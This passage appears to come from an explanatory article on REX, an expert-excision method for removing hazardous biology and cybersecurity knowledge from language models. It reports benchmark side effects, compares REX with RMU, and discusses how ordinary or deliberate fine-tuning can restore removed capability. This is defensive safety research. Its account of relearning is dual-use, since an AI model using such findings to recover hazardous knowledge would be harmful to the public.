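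RMU alone caused much less of this damage on Intern-S2. After RMU, the model scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects, compared with 68.2% after REX and 88.7% for the original. The team take this as a sign that RMU merely suppresses answers to the benchmark while excision removes knowledge. They may be right, but a developer who wants to serve doctors and biology students would still count the lower score against REX.

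When cybersecurity knowledge is removed, the MMLU average shows very little of the damage. Qwen3.5's overall score fell by only 1.7 points, but its score on four computer science subjects, which make up 3% of the questions, fell from 81.8% to 58.5%. On Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity also lowered the score on GSM8K school math problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning repaired most of that loss, raising the score to 69.9%, compared with 72.2% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, PDU did better than REX in this setting, with a lower cybersecurity score (25.1%) and a higher math score (69.8%).

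Authorized users also get slightly worse performance on the hazardous subject. After fine-tuning, the full models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on it than the original models did after the same training.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning brings knowledge back

Researchers knew before REX that further training can reverse unlearning even when no one intends it to. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and another method and found that retraining on harmless data restored the harmful capabilities. The same thing happened to the baselines in the REX experiments. RMU's biology score on Qwen3.5 rose by 34 points after fine-tuning, even though the team had removed the life-science portions of the data. The remaining data contained little biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

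It is less clear why harmless text has this effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that text on a related topic can strengthen the hidden knowledge even if the text contains none of the deleted material, but its theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes the effect to syntax that the harmless text shares with the forgotten text.

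Part of a rise after fine-tuning could also come from a general improvement in answering questions. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies networks of facts stored as vectors, separates this improvement from the return of forgotten facts by retraining a model without those facts and giving it the same fine-tuning. Nobody has pretrained a version of Qwen3.5 without hazardous biology, so no such comparison exists for REX. General improvement probably explains little of the rise here, since the original model gained less than 1 point from the same fine-tuning.

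Fine-tuning the excised models directly brought the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 to 63.0% and 64.6%, almost the same as after excision alone (62.9% and 64.3%). This suggests that fine-tuning undid REX's RMU cleanup but left the effect of the excision in place. Gemma 4 fits this interpretation less well. Its score after fine-tuning was 55.7%, far below the 70.2% after excision alone, so some of the cleanup must have survived.

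Fine-tuning with the experts attached protects the cleanup much better. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the added experts, so whatever the model learns from that text is removed with them. This can't be the whole explanation for biology, since the team had removed the life-science data. A process similar to absorption may also contribute. Qwen3.5 already scores 80.8% with its experts attached, so its predictions on biological text are good and repairing the scrambled layers would improve them little.

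This would also help explain the weaker result on Intern-S2, where reattaching the experts raised the biology score only to 61.9%, leaving much more to repair. Fine-tuning raised the full model's score by 17 points and the excised model's by 25, compared with 1 and 10 points on Qwen3.5 and 5 and 8 on Gemma 4. Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and the team did not test it.

### Who does the fine-tuning

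REX's main figure for persistence, 80% on Qwen3.5, applies when the developer fine-tunes the model with the added experts attached. A simpler option for that developer is to fine-tune the ordinary model and apply RMU last, so that no later training undoes it before release. RMU alone brought Qwen3.5's biology score to between 41.6% and 44.1%, and REX ended at 42.8%, so the two models would be released with about the same score if RMU works as well on a fine-tuned model. The team didn't test this option, since they always applied RMU before fine-tuning.

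People who train the public version after release don't have the added experts, so they can't attach them during training. In the closest test of this, the team fine-tuned the excised model directly. In biology, 40% of REX's removal survived on Qwen3.5, 35% on Intern-S2 and 51% on Gemma 4, compared with 11%, 5% and 24% for RMU with the same settings. In cybersecurity, 71 to 74% survived for REX and 51 to 66% for RMU.

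About 63% is therefore a better estimate than 43% for the biology score of a published Qwen3.5 after a user fine-tunes it. This is an inference, because the test started from the excised model before the developer had fine-tuned it, whereas a user would start from the finished public model. Nobody has published results from training that model further. Its score might rise less, because it has already learned to follow instructions, or more, if the user trains for longer or at a higher learning rate.

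REX still has an advantage over RMU in this situation. After the same training, its public model scores 63%, which is 16 points below RMU, and the difference comes from weights the user doesn't have. But the public model still has about two thirds of the original's above-chance score in hazardous biology, even though the fine-tuning data had been cleared of life science.

A user who wanted the capability back would deliberately train the model on biology. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls such relearning the most practically relevant threat to open-weight models. O'Brien's team ran such an attack on their filtered models, but Jin and colleagues did not run one on REX. Jin's team also measured hazardous knowledge only with WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so the breadth of the removal is unknown.

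### A repeat by the same laboratory

*Safin-1.5* (2026), also from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports results for REX on a fourth model, Safin-1. This time a single set of 16 added experts per layer covered both biology and cybersecurity. Excision and cleanup lowered the biology score from 82.6% to 36.2%. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning with the experts attached, the score was 40.8%, so 90% of the reduction remained. RMU alone lowered the score to 56.9%, but it rose to 81.7% after fine-tuning, leaving 3% of the reduction. In cybersecurity, REX lowered the score from 58.3% to 29.5%, and it was 32.5% after fine-tuning.

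When the Safin team fine-tuned the excised model directly, its biology score rose to 64.0%, and 40% of the removal remained. Both figures nearly match those for Qwen3.5. This agreement suggests that the gap between the developer's fine-tuning and a user's is real, but the two models may be closely related, so the results may not be independent evidence. Safin-1 has the same size and the same number of experts per layer as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and its original scores are within 1 point of that model's on both WMDP subjects and MMLU.

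The team then ran a round of safety training, in which they searched for successful attacks and trained the full model to resist them. After they deleted the added experts again, the public version scored 43.7% on biology and 33.2% on cybersecurity. REX suits repeated updates better than a one-time release, because the developer has the added experts available for each update. Applying RMU last would mean repeating the unlearning after every update. As of December 2026, no one outside the laboratory appears to have published a replication of REX or a reply to it.
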